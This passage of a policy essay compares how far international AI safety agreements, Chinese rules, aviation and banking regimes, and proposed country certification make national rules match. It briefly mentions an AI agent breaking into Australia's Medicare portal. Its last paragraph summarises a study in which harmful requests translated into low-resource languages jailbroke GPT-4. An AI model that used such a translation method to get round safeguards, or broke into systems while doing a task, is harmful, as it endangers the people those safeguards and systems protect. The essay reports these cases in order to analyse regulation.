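The $18 billion gain assumes that B's rules work as well as A's. Governments often announce that they agree on AI safety, but such agreement can mean very different things. Suppose A makes developers report stolen model weights within 72 hours. B could match A to four different degrees:

- The same words: B's government publishes a principle that developers should keep their models secure.
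- The same duty: B's law also requires developers to report stolen weights within 72 hours.
- The same enforcement: an authority in B checks whether developers comply and penalises those that stay silent.
- Acceptance of findings: if B's authority concludes that a developer's security is inadequate, A's authority acts on this without repeating the investigation.

Matching words alone would leave B's risk where it was. Acceptance of findings matters most to countries that can't afford to test models themselves.

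### Principles, promises and a treaty

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They call for AI systems to be robust, secure and safe, and the revision added that people should be able to override or switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. The G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. The principles have no legal force and set no standard that a regulator could check systems against. Their main success is a shared vocabulary. The EU and the Council of Europe both based their legal definitions of an AI system on the OECD's.

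The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, is more specific. It lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced systems, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework, a questionnaire in which developers describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

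At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The US and China both signed the declaration, but it requires nothing specific of anyone. Six months later in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They would state what level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. Governments in Seoul also planned to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, but the next summit, in Paris, ended without any.

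Evidence on whether companies kept these promises is mixed. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had promised a framework had published one, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. None of the 12 was Chinese. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was honouring the commitments.

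In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) found comparable results for similar promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. They scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points overall, but only 17 per cent for the security of model weights. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public, so the low score doesn't prove that its weights are easy to steal, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise.

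The only binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024 and has 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. Signatories must also ratify it to become full parties. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed only one ratification, by the EU in May. According to the Council of Europe, the convention enters into force more than three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. Even if four countries ratified in December 2026, it could not enter into force before April 2027.

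Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is a binding treaty in form, but so far it works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting regulation without having to change their laws, although international law forbids them from defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

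The convention would do little about severe risks even if it were in force. It covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Schwab and colleagues found that its text mentions neither loss of control nor help with weapons of mass destruction. The convention also lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway will apply the main principles to companies directly, while the EU will apply them through the AI Act. Ratification therefore appears to have given developers in the EU few, if any, new duties.

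Ten governments, including those of the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya, also formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Its members have tested the same models together to learn how differences in method change the results. This helps prepare them to accept one another's findings, but no member has promised to act on another's test results.

| Agreement | What it asks, and of whom | How far it matches rules |
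|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Governments and companies should keep AI safe | Same words |
| Hiroshima code | Developers should manage severe risks and may report how they do so | Same words, with a common questionnaire |
| Bletchley declaration | Nothing specific | Same words |
| Seoul commitments | Twenty companies should set risk thresholds and respect them | Same promises, but no legal duties |
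| Council of Europe convention | Governments must protect human rights from AI's effects | Same broad duties, once in force |
| Network of safety institutes | Institutes should compare testing methods | Groundwork for accepting findings |

### Agreement on form, disagreement on force

Countries could still adopt matching laws without a treaty. Governments in the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined have at least chosen the same subjects. Sixteen have provisions on three or more of the study's four subjects according to its abstract, or fifteen according to its conclusion. Only South Africa has no provisions on any of them.

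But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding. The EU and Brazil hold 44 of these, and ten jurisdictions have none. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries agree on the form of regulation but differ on how binding to make it. For example, sixteen jurisdictions have provisions on evaluating AI, but only six of the 136 provisions are binding. Under 90 of them, organisations can or should assess themselves, and most of those that call for a safety test don't specify what counts as passing. Uplift studies, which are especially relevant to biological weapons, appear only in the EU's Code of Practice and in a document from Britain's AI Security Institute.

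According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The detailed findings slightly contradict this, because they include Article 30 of Korea's AI law as such a duty. Under that article, companies should try to have high-impact AI certified before they offer it. This is weaker than a compulsory test, which may be why the abstract leaves it out. Either way, very few developers outside the EU have a legal duty to let anyone test their models.

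Prohibitions match even less well on severe risks. Of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. A regulator can test for a forbidden capability before a model's release, but a ban on a use can usually be enforced only after someone breaks it. Only one of the prohibitions concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. More than half do not specify who should detect violations.

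Several jurisdictions address loss of control, but their measures would be hard to combine, and a developer could meet any one of them without meeting the others. Emirati ethics guidance says AI should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a working off switch. India recommends human approval for critical actions, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

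The study's figures leave out general laws against biological weapons and hacking. Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and most have laws against breaking into computers. As in Britain and the US, these laws mainly apply to AI users rather than developers.

The study also excludes the US and China, the two countries where companies train frontier models. If both had strong, matching rules, weak rules in Chile or Switzerland would matter much less for severe risks. American states have passed laws on such risks, so the next question is whether China has similar ones.

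### China's rules and the dialogue with Washington

China has stricter control over the release of AI models than any American state, but it uses that control mainly for purposes other than preventing rare but severe risks. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and neither California nor the EU has a comparable numerical threshold.

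The questions mainly concern political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore test a dangerous agent internally, or offer a model only abroad, without passing the assessment.

In China, severe AI risks appear mostly in documents that don't bind companies. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments. Since January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to strengthening its monitoring of AI risks, but it sets no specific duty for frontier developers.

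China and the West increasingly describe severe risks in the same terms, but their binding duties differ. The gap may be easier to close than it looks, because China's regulator can already keep a model off the market and could probably add questions about pathogens and cyberattacks to the required tests without a new statute. Those changes still wouldn't cover a company's internal use of a model or weights it has already published.

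The US and Chinese governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that they also don't settle what information each side would share.

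Both statements promised another exchange by the end of November. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the countries were setting up the channel. He also said he expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. It was unclear from his remarks whether the promised exchange had taken place.

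Governments can use a shared incident channel only for incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely trigger. Something like this happened to Australia's Medicare portal, and OpenAI took 83 days to report it. If the portal had been Chinese, the US could not have warned China through the channel until OpenAI had noticed the break-in and told the US government, and no federal law required OpenAI to report it.

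The channel also works only if the other side answers. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Still, a country attacked by an AI agent could easily mistake the attack for a deliberate one, and a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The channel would therefore be worth having even if neither country changed its rules.

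### How aviation and banking made national rules match

Civil aviation comes closest to meeting all four tests. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries must accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the rules behind them meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the standards, and a country that doesn't follow one is supposed to say so.

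Until ICAO began compulsory audits in 1999, nobody had systematically checked whether countries met the international aviation standards they had accepted decades earlier. Inspectors ask each country hundreds of questions about its aviation law, staff, licensing and inspections. In recent years the average country has satisfied roughly 70 per cent of the requirements. The audits measure how well governments can supervise airlines, not how often planes crash, but the results show that many countries still fall well short of the standards.

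ICAO can't fine a country with a poor score, but other countries can restrict that country's airlines. The US has assessed foreign aviation authorities itself since 1992. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the US. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in September 2023, but this took 28 months even with a large neighbouring market at stake.

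No treaty requires countries to adopt international banking standards. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on how much capital banks should hold, and each member then writes the standard into its own rules. Since 2012 the committee has graded how closely those rules match the standard. In December 2014 it judged the US "largely compliant" and the EU "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty. Members also missed the committee's January 2023 deadline for its latest reforms, and the UK postponed most of them until 2027.

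Even matching rules can produce different results. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked large banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans. Their answers differed so much that a bank with a 10 per cent capital ratio could have reported anything from about 8 to 12 per cent using another bank's methods. AI developers that follow identical rules could disagree at least as much about whether a model is dangerous, because their tests are much newer than the banks' methods.

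Both systems are better than leaving each country to regulate alone, and both let countries keep their own regulators. But audits improved compliance most where another country could withhold something valuable from countries that failed them.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the same kind of pressure for AI. Countries would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for civilian frontier AI and certify whether each country's regulation meets them. National regulators would still supervise the companies, so a country wouldn't have to let foreign inspectors see its developers' secrets. A country without enough expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

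Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Certification could require a country to enforce these restrictions. Normally each country hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing an offender, but under this rule a country that quietly kept trading would risk losing its own certificate.

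The import ban would be much harder to enforce for AI than for airlines. An aircraft has to land at an airport, where officials know which country registered it. A customs officer inspecting a shipment of pumps can't see which AI model helped design them. Suppose a manufacturer earns $100 million a year from selling to certified countries, and there is a 2 per cent chance that they will catch it using an uncertified model and ban its goods for a year. Its expected loss is $2 million, so if the model saves it $5 million a year, the manufacturer will keep using it.

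The size of China's trade is another problem. China exports goods worth more than $3.5 trillion a year, and uncertified models may soon be used at some stage in making most of them. If China stayed out of the certified group, banning all such goods would hurt the importing countries so badly that they would probably not enforce the ban. They could more credibly ban only AI services and products that contain an uncertified model, but China would lose less from that. A country that trades more with China than with the certified group might also prefer to stay out.

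The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and is one of the proposal's models, has had this difficulty. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. A 2021 working paper from the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, which would put heavy pressure on a small economy. In a 2016 review, the task force found the US non-compliant with several standards, including one on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never put the US on the list.

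Restrictions on chips have better prospects, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips and a large training run needs thousands of them. A Gulf state that wanted to host a frontier developer would have a strong reason to seek certification if it could not buy the chips without it. This would help to stop risky development from moving to countries with weak rules. The restrictions would put less pressure on China, which has been subject to US chip controls since October 2022 and has responded by building up its own chip industry. They would put almost no pressure on the US, whose companies design most of these chips.

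Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller group of countries and expanding it, which seems sensible. Certification could hold the group together and discourage others from undercutting it. But certification probably couldn't force the US or China to join, so it would work against the most severe risks only if both governments already wanted a common standard.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

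Uniform rules can also spread an error. Under the Basel II rules, a bank following the standard method needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 of top-rated mortgage securities, and US regulators had used the same figure since 2002. These securities lost much of their value in 2007 and 2008, when banks in several countries held large amounts of them. The shared rule had made the same bad investment attractive to many banks, though it did not cause the financial crisis by itself.

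Accepting another country's findings is similarly risky. US officials certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and other countries relied largely on their work. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, after software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and many other countries did so before the US. These countries had accepted the mistaken certification, but they had kept the power to ground the plane themselves, so they didn't have to wait for the US to act.

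AI regulators in different countries, like overlapping regulators within one country, should share definitions and findings but keep some independent tests. A common definition of a serious incident could help them combine their reports and notice patterns sooner. But if they all relied on the same test, a model that passed it despite a dangerous flaw would pass everywhere.

Rules that a few countries write may also fit others badly. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its convention. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members, so none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Copying another jurisdiction's rules can also fail at home. One expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted said that the Chilean government's AI bill closely follows the EU's AI Act, and that universities, companies and civil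 society groups all opposed the bill at public hearings.

Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would place more demanding duties on developers than most rich countries do, so poorer countries do not necessarily want weaker rules. Neither bill had passed by the end of July 2026. Kenyan and Nigerian regulators may have fewer staff to enforce such duties, which is a reason to share test results with them.

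Leaving countries out of the rules can also make everyone less safe. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests, compared with about 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is an old model and developers have had time to improve, but anyone with a translation program could have used this method from any country. A testing standard that covered only the languages of the countries that wrote it would have missed the problem.
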